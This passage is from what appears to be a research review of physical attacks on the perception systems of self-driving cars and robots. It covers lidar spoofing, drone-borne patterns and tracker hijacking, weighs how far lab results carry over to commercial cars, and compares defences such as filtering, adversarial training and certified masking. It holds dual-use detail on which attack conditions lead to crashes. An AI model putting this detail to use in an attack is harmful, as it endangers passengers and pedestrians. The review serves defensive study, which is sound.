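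Zhu and colleagues found that the most damaging positions for the objects are mostly around the edges of the car. The detector learns to recognise vehicles by their outline, and a distant car returns so few points that several extra ones can distort that outline. The objects' shape hardly matters. In tests on recorded data, moving them by up to 40 centimetres barely changed the success rate, so a drone that drifts a little could still carry out the attack, which is a great advantage over a laser.

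The team calls the attack black-box. The attacker doesn't need the detector's parameters but must be able to send it data and see the results. The team also recorded the target car from many directions with a similar lidar before choosing the positions. An outsider might find it hard to get this access and these recordings for a commercial vehicle.

In the physical test, the researchers drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards the target car at about 2 metres per second (7 km/h), from 30 metres away to 5 metres, while the drones hovered in place. The detector missed the target car in 88.5 per cent of the 801 lidar frames. Depending on the direction of approach, it missed the car in 97 to 100 per cent of frames at 25 to 30 metres and in 79 to 83 per cent at 5 to 10 metres. This decline fits the explanation, because a nearer car returns more points and has a clearer outline. The researchers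 tested only this low speed, and they measured missed detections, not braking.

The target car's own echoes remained in the point cloud throughout. Software that treats any solid cluster of points in its path as an obstacle, whether or not it looks like a car, should therefore still detect something to stop for. The drones are also visible obstacles close to the car they are meant to hide.

### False lidar signals at driving speed

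Before 2024, nearly all tests of lidar spoofing used a stationary sensor. Sato and colleagues list three exceptions. In two, the victim moved at no more than 5 km/h, and in the third, the attacker and victim travelled side by side at the same speed. In their own study, the victim travelled at up to 60 km/h, but the attacker's device stayed in one place beside a straight, flat test road. It turned to follow the victim and began the attack from about 110 metres away.

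The main test was a removal attack meant to hide a pedestrian standing near the device. A human drove the victim's car, and the team ran an object detector on the lidar data. They used one lidar with only basic protection and another with *pulse fingerprinting*, which checks whether returning light carries the sensor's own signature. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures without an attack are 100 minus the published detection rates.

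| Distance to pedestrian | Basic lidar, no attack | Basic lidar, attack at 60 km/h | Fingerprinting lidar, no attack | Fingerprinting lidar, attack at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50–60 m | 6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40–50 m | 11 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 30–40 m | 0 | 100 | 47 | 87 |
| 20–30 m | 0 | 96 | 51 | 50 |
| 10–20 m | 0 | 85 | 50 | 72 |
| 0–10 m | 50 | 85 | 68 | 27 |

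The attack had a large effect on the basic lidar at distances down to 10 metres. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance from 60 km/h as 20 metres, excluding reaction time, so a car that relied on this sensor alone would probably detect the pedestrian too late to stop. Higher speed did not weaken the attack at any distance, which suggests that the aiming kept up.

Against the fingerprinting lidar, however, the attack had a clear effect beyond 30 metres, none at 20 to 30 metres and a partial effect between 10 and 20 metres. The team attribute the decline to frames in which their device failed to pick up the lidar's signal. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian in half the frames with or without the attack, so the published success rates of 40 to 50 per cent at that range are no evidence that the attack worked. The detector is also a poor baseline because it missed the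 pedestrian so often without interference.

An injection attack on an older lidar created a false wall. The wall was densest at 20 to 30 metres, with about 1,000 points at 60 km/h, and thinned to about 250 points at 50 to 60 metres and 410 within 10 metres. The attacker has to predict where the lidar is scanning, so newer sensors that randomise their timing defeat the attack.

Finally, the team attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into it. A false wall made the vehicle stop and stay stopped while the attack lasted. The removal run reached only 5 km/h and the false-wall run only 15 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider a high-speed crash very likely feasible, but they did not test a software-controlled vehicle at high speed.

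The device also turned only from side to side, because the road was flat and the height of the victim's lidar was known. A drone would have to carry the equipment and correct for height as well. The closest test of a travelling attacker is in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which disturbs the lidar with electromagnetic interference instead of light. In one scenario, the attacker's car followed the victim's closely while a person inside aimed by hand. The paper reports that attacks hid objects more than 80 per cent of the time within 4 metres. The victim's car stayed below 10 km/h, and the main difficulties were the changing gap and the vibration of the cars. Electromagnetic interference needs less exact aim than a laser, but at normal traffic speeds a gap of 4 metres would be conspicuous and dangerous for the attacker.

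Some robots also use lidar to locate themselves, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. False points can shift the best match, and the robot then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this against a moving robot, with the attacker at the roadside. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the robot's fixed route and that the robot locates itself by lidar alone. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to city streets and indoor spaces, where many distinctive features had often defeated earlier versions. The paper also reports that the robot's own motion sensors can reveal the attack and reduce the drift.

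### From a wrong reading to a wrong action

Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, reviewed 71 papers and divided the attacks by how far the resulting error spreads. A *perception-level* attack makes one function produce a wrong estimate. In a *vehicle-level* attack, the error also carries through planning and control to the vehicle's final action.

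Xu and colleagues traced seven routes from sensor to action. False motion readings can destabilise a drone directly, without first causing a planning error. A false position can make a drone land because it appears to be in a no-fly zone, or lead a car to the wrong destination if the attacker shifts the position gradually. A false obstacle makes a car brake. Some routes go from sensor to action twice. For example, false motion readings trigger an unnecessary image correction, which blurs the picture and causes a misclassification. The review derived 103 possible attacks from a model of these routes, and earlier work had already carried out 26 of them. Xu and colleagues tested two new methods on recorded data and in simulation, so most of the other 77 are hypotheses about what an attacker could do.

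By this division, the adaptive laser and the hovering drones caused only wrong readings. The projected speed limit did too, because the product only informs the driver, as did the high-speed tests, because a human was driving. Autoware's behaviour changed when it collided with the inflatable car and when it stopped at the false wall.

Injection and removal also differ in how long they must work to change what the victim does. A false wall that appears for a few frames may be enough to trigger hard braking, but a removal attack has to keep working until the victim can no longer stop in time. If the detector misses the object with probability $p$ in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of hiding it for $n$ frames in a row is $p^{n}$. Over ten frames, a miss rate of 96 per cent gives a 66 per cent chance of hiding the object throughout, and a miss rate of 85 per cent gives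 a 20 per cent chance. Real frames are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A later review, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gives similar conditions for a removal attack to end in a collision. The missed detections must be nearly continuous and last until the victim is close, and the attack must work on a moving target. The lidar must also dominate the victim's sensor fusion, because a camera or radar that still detects the object could correct the error.

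## How far the results carry over to deployed vehicles and robots

A perception error passes through several pieces of software before it affects how a vehicle or robot moves, and each can weaken the error or make it worse. Suppose an adversarial pattern makes a car's detector miss a stop sign in many video frames. The tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames, may keep a record of the sign during the gaps. The planner needs that record only by the point where the car must begin to brake. The controller then spreads the braking over seconds, so one bad command hardly changes the speed. If the detector finds the sign for long enough before the braking point, the car stops as usual.

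### Errors that fade and errors that grow

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs survive this process. They printed full-size signs with patterns from three attack methods, filmed them along the path of an approaching car from 45 metres away to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found them at each distance. They then fed detections at the same rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers. The car drove at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

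The car did not cross the stop line in any of the five combinations of attack and detector, although by the usual measure the attacks succeeded about 45 per cent of the time on average. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

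The usual measure also overstates the effect of some attacks. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent, which is the detector's miss rate averaged over nine distance ranges. But that detector couldn't find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for a clean sign was about 66 per cent, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the design of the attacks. Earlier researchers had optimised them for a mix of sign sizes that doesn't match how signs appear to a car's camera as it approaches, and had ignored braking distance and the rest of the driving system. Attacks that accounted for these factors raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 per cent (presumably percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero). The original attacks therefore failed because they caused errors at the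 wrong distances, so their failure doesn't show that the simulated car was safe.

Perception errors that look minor by standard measures can also cause collisions. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for such errors in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They worked in simulation and fed the errors directly to the tracking and planning software, without a physical attack. They first hid one vehicle at a time to find an omission that caused a crash, then shortened the omission. Finally, they tried replacing missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, and kept a change only if the crash still happened.

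In a left turn across traffic, the car crashed after one missed detection out of 390, with an average position error of 6 centimetres. The same software had not crashed in 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each test situation. Most of the harmful error sequences also scored better on perception quality than 99 per cent of a leading detector's normal results. They were harmful because the search concentrated the errors in the moments when the two vehicles were close.

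However, most of these sequences became harmless after slight random changes, even while their quality scores stayed high. A physical attacker can't place errors to within a few centimetres in chosen frames, so would have trouble reproducing them. An attack on the tracker needs less precision because the tracker itself prolongs the error.

### How a false position survives tracking

A tracker usually starts to follow an object only after the detector has found it in several successive frames, and drops it only after several successive misses, which filters out brief errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, say that an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to have much effect. Their attack instead exploits the tracker's tendency to keep following an object after the detector misses it.

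In its simplest form, a tracker predicts where an object will be in the next frame from its last position and velocity:

$$\hat p_{t+1}=p_t+v_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $p_t$ and $v_t$ are the estimated position and velocity, and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. If a new detection overlaps the predicted position enough, the tracker matches it to the same object and updates both estimates. In *ControlLoc*, a patch on the back of the attacker's car suppresses the car's real bounding box and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker matches it to the car and adds sideways motion to the velocity estimate. The next predicted position is then farther to that side.

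The patch only has to work for a few frames. After that, the car's real box no longer overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker treats the car as a new object. The planner receives the old, drifting track for up to $R$ more frames, and receives the car's real position only after the detector has found the car in $H$ successive frames. At a false sideways speed of 1 metre per second, a track kept for three seconds drifts 3 metres, most of the width of a lane.

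The attacker can use this drift to make a parked car appear to move into the victim's path, so that the victim brakes unnecessarily, or to make a car ahead appear to move out of the path, so that the victim hits it. On clips from two public driving-video datasets, the attack took over the track in 98.1 per cent of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. The attacker had full access to the detector but not to the tracker.

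For a physical test, Ma and colleagues put a patch about 74 centimetres square on the back of an ordinary saloon car and filmed it with a camera set up like Apollo's. They ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the recordings, and the attack succeeded in 77.5 per cent of the 40 videos. It worked better on a sunny rooftop (85 per cent) than inside a car park (70 per cent). Then they gave the position of a hijacked track to a simulated car running Apollo at 20 and 40 km/h. The simulated car braked unnecessarily in 91.3 per cent of the false-obstacle runs and collided in 71.3 per cent of the other runs.

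The test used a real patch on a real car, but the system under attack was software, and the collisions happened in a simulator that was given the result of the hijack rather than the patch itself. The combined figure of 81.3 per cent also seems to cover only cases where the patch had already hijacked the track. If so, the chance that the patch hijacks the track and then causes a dangerous action is closer to 63 per cent (0.775 × 0.813).

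### What the system-level studies reached

In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with 9,748 papers from January 2017 to January 2024. They kept 21 that attacked a deep-learning model in an autonomous vehicle and reported a failure of the vehicle as a whole. They classified 17 of these as using only simulation or driving software, two as using small drones, and two as using full-size commercial cars.

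Fifteen of the 21 studies reported a collision with another vehicle, an obstacle or the edge of the road. In the rest, vehicles left the road or lane, stopped for objects that weren't there or, in the case of Hanfeld and colleagues' drone, followed the wrong target. Only one study reported collisions with pedestrians. These counts are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because the selection excluded papers in which researchers attacked a vehicle but reported no failure of its behaviour.

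In one of the two studies on commercial cars, white marks on the road led a Tesla Model S towards the oncoming lane. In the other, a Tesla Model X and a Renault Captur with a Mobileye product treated projected images as real signs or objects, and the reported reactions included braking. These are two of only four studies in the taxonomy in which the attacker worked without access to the model. Both attacks showed the car something that resembled a real feature of the road. Such attacks depend less on the details of a particular model than attacks that use abstract patterns.

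Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise several attacks that use moving objects, including a drone used by Hanfeld and colleagues, a vehicle that carries a patch in front of the victim, and a lead car whose speed and position trigger a hidden fault. The lead-car attack also needs tampered training data, so it isn't purely physical. They nevertheless describe existing attack objects as static and single out only the drone. But neither of the studies on commercial cars depended on a vehicle or drone that manoeuvred around the victim.

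### Tests on cars that people can buy

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) claimed the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and altered signs to fool them, using only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage. They then drove past the printed signs in a production car, knowing nothing about its sign-recognition model, and reported that the signs fooled it consistently. The claim concerns only one car's system, and the team worked in an automotive security unit at the car-electronics company Harman, so it had some interest in finding the problem.

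A broader test gave a much less alarming result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attack methods on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. One was the sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues introduced. The team made the stickers for two research detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. All the attacks were meant to hide a sign, and one counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver.

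| Car | Sign | Attack combinations that worked | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The team ran each combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, and the rest always failed. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent the original papers reported for transfer between research models. The third method had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed in all ten combinations here.

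Despite the low average, the second car had a serious weakness. In one of the successful combinations, Eykholt and colleagues' method worked against the car's stop-sign recognition in all three attempts, although it had transferred between research models in only 18.9 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer and kept the car's identity secret.

The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because the team added up the total sales of five brands, though it tested only four, and treated every model of a brand as equivalent to the one it drove.

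### Why success on research models often doesn't carry over

The simplest reason attacks may fail on deployed cars is that manufacturers keep their detection models secret, and attacks developed on other models transfer unreliably. Wang and colleagues found a second possible reason in how the cars use their detections. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models still registered the sign. A typical tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

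As with lidar, hiding something is harder than inventing it, and this memory widens the gap. Divide the approach into $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $f$ be the attack's chance of success in each. If the periods are independent,

$$P_{\text{hide}}=f^{\,m},\qquad P_{\text{invent}}=1-(1-f)^{m}$$

The second formula gives the chance of at least one success, which is enough to make the car register a false sign. With $f$ at 50 per cent and five periods, the first formula gives 3 per cent and the second gives 97 per cent.

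When the team applied this reasoning to published attacks, the success rate of one hiding method fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. For another method, they estimated a 12.4 per cent chance of hiding a sign from an unfamiliar detector and a 64.2 per cent chance of making it detect a sign that wasn't there. The team calculated these figures from tests on research detectors. The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding, so the 28 failures are not evidence about false signs, which should be easier to produce.

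Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the first car had no such memory and still resisted all six attacks, while the second car had it and failed twice. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. The team drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gives a car up to 22 seconds to find the sign. At 30 mph it would have less than four. If an attack had a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide the sign throughout about 10 per cent of approaches at the test speed and 68 per cent at 30 mph.

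### The case for and against a practical threat

Most of this evidence can support scepticism about attacks on deployed vehicles and robots. The attacker usually needs the victim's model, which a manufacturer is unlikely to provide. The error has to occur at the right distance and last longer than the tracker or the car's memory can compensate for. An attacker's vehicle also has to stay in position in traffic, and failure to do so stopped some of JackZebra's hijacks even in simulation. There are also easier ways to cause harm, such as taking down a stop sign or standing in front of a robotaxi to stop it.

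Some of these obstacles depend on the car's design, though, and designs are changing. An end-to-end driving model may have no separate tracker or stored list of signs to limit the effect of an error, although it may still learn to use earlier frames. Seven of the 21 studies in the taxonomy attacked end-to-end models, which Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider highly vulnerable because they act directly on raw sensor data. A car that relies on cameras alone also has no second type of sensor that could reveal a false image. Adding other sensors doesn't fully solve the problem, since ten of the 21 studies attacked systems that combine several types, and neither lidar nor radar can detect the colour of a traffic light.

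A moving attacker can stay at the distance where its pattern works best, which avoids one of the problems that defeated the stop-sign attacks. The victim also relies constantly on its estimate of where the vehicle ahead is. *ControlLoc* needs to work in only a few frames, so the objection that an attack must succeed almost perfectly for several seconds is less relevant.

There is most reason to doubt that the results carry over when an outsider tries to hide a sign from an unfamiliar commercial car. There is less reason to doubt it for attacks that create false objects or signs, because a driving system may act on a brief error or remember it. These tests provide little evidence either way about attacks from a moving vehicle on a commercial self-driving car, because they used signs, road markings and projected images, and most of the systems tested only assist or inform a human driver.

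### Why a real attack might go unrecognised

Experiments can't show whether anyone has used one machine to mislead another outside research. Vandalizing a robotaxi and breaking into its network are different kinds of incidents. So is jamming satellite navigation, which drowns out a positioning signal but doesn't mislead a model about what is in front of it.

An attack of this kind might leave little for an investigator to find. The attacker can switch off the screen or projector and drive away the vehicle that carried it. The victim's behaviour may look like an ordinary fault. When the attacks on the second commercial car succeeded, the only symptom was a missing sign on the display, and a driver would probably assume the camera had missed it. JackZebra's simulated victims broke few traffic rules on the way to the wrong destination.

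To recognise an attack, an investigator would need the camera or lidar recordings, the detector's output from the same moments, and access to the model to test whether the suspicious pattern caused the error. They couldn't distinguish an attack from a normal perception failure using a crash report that records only speed, braking and damage. A lack of attacks in accident records would therefore be only weak evidence that none had happened, and an unexplained crash would be equally weak evidence that one had.

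The table rates each class of attack by the most realistic setting in which researchers caused a wrong reading and a wrong action. It covers only experiments; a confirmed incident would rank above all of them. A dash means researchers did not measure the victim's actions.

| Class of attack | Wrong reading | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a drone | Small drones | Small drones |
| Patch or screen on a vehicle | Full-size car carrying a patch, with the victim's software run on video | Small model cars; collisions only in simulation |
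| Camouflage that depends on viewing angle | Altered recordings | Altered recordings (planned braking only) |
| Readable text on a decoy vehicle | Altered images | – |
| Misleading movement | Simulation | Simulation |
| Projected signs or objects | Commercial product, including a test from a drone | Commercial car |
| Laser line on a road sign | Simulation and altered video | – |
| Drones that hide a car from lidar | Full-size research vehicle | – |
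| False lidar signals | Full-size research vehicle, with a roadside attacker | Small vehicle, with a roadside attacker |

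## Detecting, removing and withstanding hostile patterns in images

A hostile pattern on a drone, a screen or a car's bodywork reaches the victim's model as part of a camera image. The victim's developers can alter the image before the model receives it, train the model to tolerate such patterns, or compare the model's outputs on several altered copies. A victim that can move its camera can also view the scene from another position. These defences don't protect against false lidar echoes or misleading manoeuvres, and many of them would probably miss a readable sign, because its plain letters look like those on any other sign.

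Most published tests of a defence show attacks succeeding less often, but this is weak evidence if the attacker made the pattern for an undefended model. An *adaptive attack*, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is the fairer test because an adversary who can obtain the victim's model can probably obtain the defence too. A *certified defence* doesn't need this test because it has a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum patch size.

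### Filtering and masking

Adversarial patches usually contain many abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. *Local gradient smoothing* measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ in each small area of a camera frame and blurs the areas with the most abrupt changes. The output is a frame of the same size, which goes to the driving model as usual.

Sun and colleagues tested this filter against JackZebra, an attack that hijacks a car using a display on the car ahead. The filter took 10.7 milliseconds per frame, within the 50 milliseconds available to a car that processes 20 frames a second, and reduced successful hijacks of TCP from 13 to 9 of the 14 one-intersection routes.

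The result is weaker than it looks. Four routes changed outcome, all in the filter's favour. If the filter had no effect and each of these routes was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction with probability $2\times(1/2)^4 = 0.125$. In those four runs, the victim also completed 98 to 99 per cent of the hostile route before drifting off it, so a passenger would have been almost as badly off as in a successful hijack.

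Sun and colleagues ran this attack with the same settings as in the undefended runs, so it wasn't adaptive. An attacker who knew about the filter could do at least as well, because they could still use the original patterns. Even after smoothing, the gradients in the patch were about ten times as strong as those in the surrounding background, so the filter had left much of the pattern intact.

Other filters use a neural network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. PatchZero then blanks those pixels, while Segment and Complete first extends the marked area to a full patch shape. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares several filters with its own defence on face recognition in simulation. The attacker had white-box access and used a patch filling 8 per cent of the image to stop the system from recognising a person. The table shows the system's accuracy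 without a patch and how often the attack succeeded.

| Filter | Accuracy without a patch (%) | Best of four ordinary attacks (% success) | Adaptive attack (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JPEG compression | 90.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 83.5 | 77.9 | 78.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 86.8 | 92.8 | 65.2 |
| PatchZero | 87.6 | 58.4 | 88.9 |

PatchZero looked like the best filter until the attacker took it into account. Against one of the ordinary attacks, it had let through only 6.9 per cent. The adaptive attack did worse against Segment and Complete than the best ordinary attack did. An informed attacker could use that ordinary attack instead, so the adaptive result of 65.2 per cent is too favourable to the filter. The comparison may also be unfair to both masking methods, because Wu and colleagues trained the methods' patch-finding networks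 on random noise to match the conditions for their own defence.

Filters can also miss patterns that don't look like typical patches. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, explain why this happens with the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used on road signs. Plain black and white stickers have little texture, so a filter that searches for abrupt changes will probably miss them. Other filters look for the region that most influences the classifier, but the stickers work together with the rest of the sign and don't dominate the result. On one pedestrian-crossing sign, the stickers moved the classifier's attention away from the sign, so such a filter would have removed the wrong part of the image.

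For a defender who knows nothing about the attack, Zhao and Stamm propose making many copies of the image and altering different, randomly chosen squares in each. The software can paint the squares black or white, or fill them in from their surroundings. The classifier then labels every copy, and the most common label is used. The method assumes that altering squares destroys the stickers' effect more easily than it makes the sign unrecognisable. Zhao and Stamm report better results than existing defences on photographs of 90 signs with stickers. However, they made the stickers with the original attack method, which takes no account of a defence, so this wasn't an adaptive test.

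### Cleaning the image with a generative model

Blurring or blanking a region also destroys whatever was really there. Some defenses use a generative model to try to restore it. A *diffusion model* learns to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. To clean a camera frame, the software adds enough random noise to hide the pattern's fine structure, and the model then removes the noise in steps. The resulting frame should show the same scene without the pattern. DiffPure works this way. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another diffusion-based method, DIFFender, which uses a text-guided model both to find the patch and to restore the image.

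Sun and colleagues reported that DiffPure adds a delay of about 200 milliseconds per frame, four times the limit for a system running at 20 frames per second. They considered it unsuitable for real-time driving and did not test it against JackZebra, so their study gives no evidence of whether it would stop the hijack, whether or not the attacker adapts to it.

The effect on ordinary accuracy depends on how much of the image the diffusion model redraws. The model produces a plausible scene that may not match the real one, and it could replace a distant cyclist with empty road. Physical patterns increase this risk. Kurakin and colleagues found that printing and photographing an image destroys very fine changes, so a pattern that works on a vehicle has to be fairly coarse. Noise strong enough to hide a coarse pattern will also hide real objects of a similar size.

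Zhu and colleagues add that researchers usually judge cleaning methods by whether a model recognises the cleaned picture and whether the method found the patch. Neither measure shows whether the picture retains the information a robot needs for its next movement.

### Training on attacked images

*Adversarial training* changes the model and leaves the image alone. The developers make hostile patterns for the model during training, insert them into training images, and train the model to give the correct answer anyway. In general form, they look for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

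$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;J\big(f_{\theta}(x\oplus\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x\oplus\delta$ is the image $x$ with the pattern $\delta$ inserted, and $J$ is again the loss, now measured from the correct answer $y$. The inner maximization finds the worst pattern for the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it. The finished model processes frames as an ordinary model does, with no extra delay, which is a large advantage for a car. Training takes more computation, because the developers have to compute new attacks as the model changes.

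Defenders who use adversarial training can't compute exactly which pattern would most increase the model's error, so they train on the strongest one that a short search finds. The model may then learn to resist that kind of pattern but remain vulnerable to others, just as Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner learned to resist one opponent and then lost to the next.

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a face-recognition model trained against noisy rectangles offered almost no protection. An adaptive attack stopped it from recognising people in 95.5 per cent of cases. Its accuracy without a patch was 79.6 per cent, 9 points below the undefended model's. Training PatchZero's patch-finding network on attacked images worked better. The best ordinary attack succeeded in 20.4 per cent of cases, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in 69.4 per cent. These results come from one task and one training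 setup. A longer search during training might have given better protection, but it would have needed more computation.

### A guarantee from overlapping masks

Zhao and Stamm's method offers no guarantee, because the random squares may miss the stickers. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) places the masks systematically, so that at least one is sure to cover the whole patch. The defender must choose in advance how large a patch to allow for. The defence takes an image and any existing image classifier, and returns a single label.

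Suppose the image is $n$ pixels wide and the largest expected patch is $p$ pixels wide. A mask of width $m$ moves across the image in steps of $s$ pixels. One of its positions always covers the patch completely if

$$m \ge p+s-1$$

For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, a mask 64 pixels wide moved in steps of 33 pixels needs only six positions in each direction, or 36 in total.

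The classifier labels the image 36 times, once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it tests each mask that produced a minority label by adding each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask and classifying the results. If all of these labels match the minority label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

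The guarantee applies to any image $x$ that the classifier $F$ labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present:

$$F(x\odot m_0\odot m_1)=y\quad\text{for all masks } m_0,m_1$$

where $\odot$ means applying a mask and $y$ is the correct label. Now suppose an attacker adds a patch. At least one first-round mask covers it and yields the correct label, so the classifier can't agree unanimously on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and again yields the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch has already removed the attacker's influence, so every second mask yields the correct label and PatchCleanser returns it. The attacker can know all of this and still not change the result.

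Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With masks for a square patch that fills 2 per cent of the image, it labelled 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for the same classifier without the defence. The guarantee held for 62.1 per cent of the test images, and for 96.4 per cent on a subset with ten easily distinguished categories. The guaranteed figures are lower limits on accuracy against any patch of the stated size, so the team did not need to run adaptive attacks.

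Checking the guarantee's condition requires the correct label and an image without a patch. Xiang and colleagues can therefore measure what proportion of images in a test set are guaranteed to be safe, but a car can't check whether the guarantee covers the current camera frame.

PatchCleanser is also slow. At full strength it took 672 milliseconds an image, long enough for a car at 15 metres per second to travel 10 metres. With fewer, larger masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, but the guarantee covered only 44.3 per cent of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked predictions in parallel or checking only some of the frames in a video. *PatchCURE* (2023) is designed to reduce the computation, for example by masking an intermediate stage of the network's calculation instead of the image.

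### Large displays and several carriers

The guarantee doesn't depend on where the patch is, so an attacker gains nothing by moving it around the image. Size does matter, and the apparent size of a display grows as its carrier comes closer. A display of width $W$ at distance $d$ fills a proportion

$$\frac{W}{2d\tan(\phi/2)}$$

of the image's width, where $\phi$ is the camera's angle of view. The table applies this to a square display 1.5 metres wide and a camera with a 60-degree view and a square image. The guaranteed accuracies are PatchCleanser's results on ImageNet for patches of the same apparent size.

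| Patch width (image is 224 pixels wide) | Share of image area | Distance of a 1.5-metre display | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2% | 9.1 m | 62.1 |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 4.5 m | 46.1 |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 2.6 m | 20.5 |

At normal driving distances, a large rear display would stay within the patch sizes that PatchCleanser can handle. The margin is smaller in slow traffic, such as at a junction, because the display looks larger when vehicles are close together. If the defender has allowed for a 32-pixel patch, PatchCleanser's guarantee no longer applies once the display is closer than 9 metres. Allowing for a larger patch requires larger masks, which hide more of the real scene.

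Painted camouflage covers the object that the victim has to recognise, so a mask large enough to hide the pattern on Ju and colleagues' vehicle would hide the vehicle as well. The classifier would then be unlikely to label the masked image correctly, and the condition for the guarantee would fail.

Several carriers are harder to defend against than one large display. A defender who has allowed for only one patch has no guarantee if two drones each carry one. To allow for two patches, PatchCleanser has to mask two places at once. With 36 mask positions there are 630 pairs, so the first round takes 630 predictions instead of 36. Certifying an image means checking it with four masks at once instead of two. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the guarantee held for 45.8 per cent of images with two patches that each covered 1 per cent of the image, compared with 63.2 per cent with one patch that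 covered 2 per cent.

The guarantee also covers only an image's label. A self-driving car has to locate objects as well, and an end-to-end driving model outputs a path. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one image, but a correct list doesn't give the objects' positions or a steering angle.

Minority Reports, an older masking method, has the easier task of detecting a patch without recovering the correct label. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it could certify at most 74.3 per cent of images. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm continually. If the car stops whenever the alarm sounds, the attacker can immobilise it with any patch the method detects.

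### Looking again from another viewpoint

The 2025 survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* points out that several patch defences, including certified ones, operate on pixels and were not designed for embodied systems. A robot can also defend itself by moving, because a patch that works from one angle may fail from another.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, Embodied Active Defense, combines two learned models. The perception model takes the current view and a memory of earlier views, then outputs an answer and an updated memory. The policy model uses this memory to decide how to turn the camera next. Training should lead it to choose the view that most reduces the uncertainty about the correct answer:

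$$\max_{\text{movement}}\;\big[H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)\big]$$

where $H$ is uncertainty about the answer $y$, $b_{t-1}$ is the memory so far and $o_t$ is the new view. The face-recognition version took up to four views. Wu and colleagues trained it with patches of random noise, so that it wouldn't specialise in one kind of attack.

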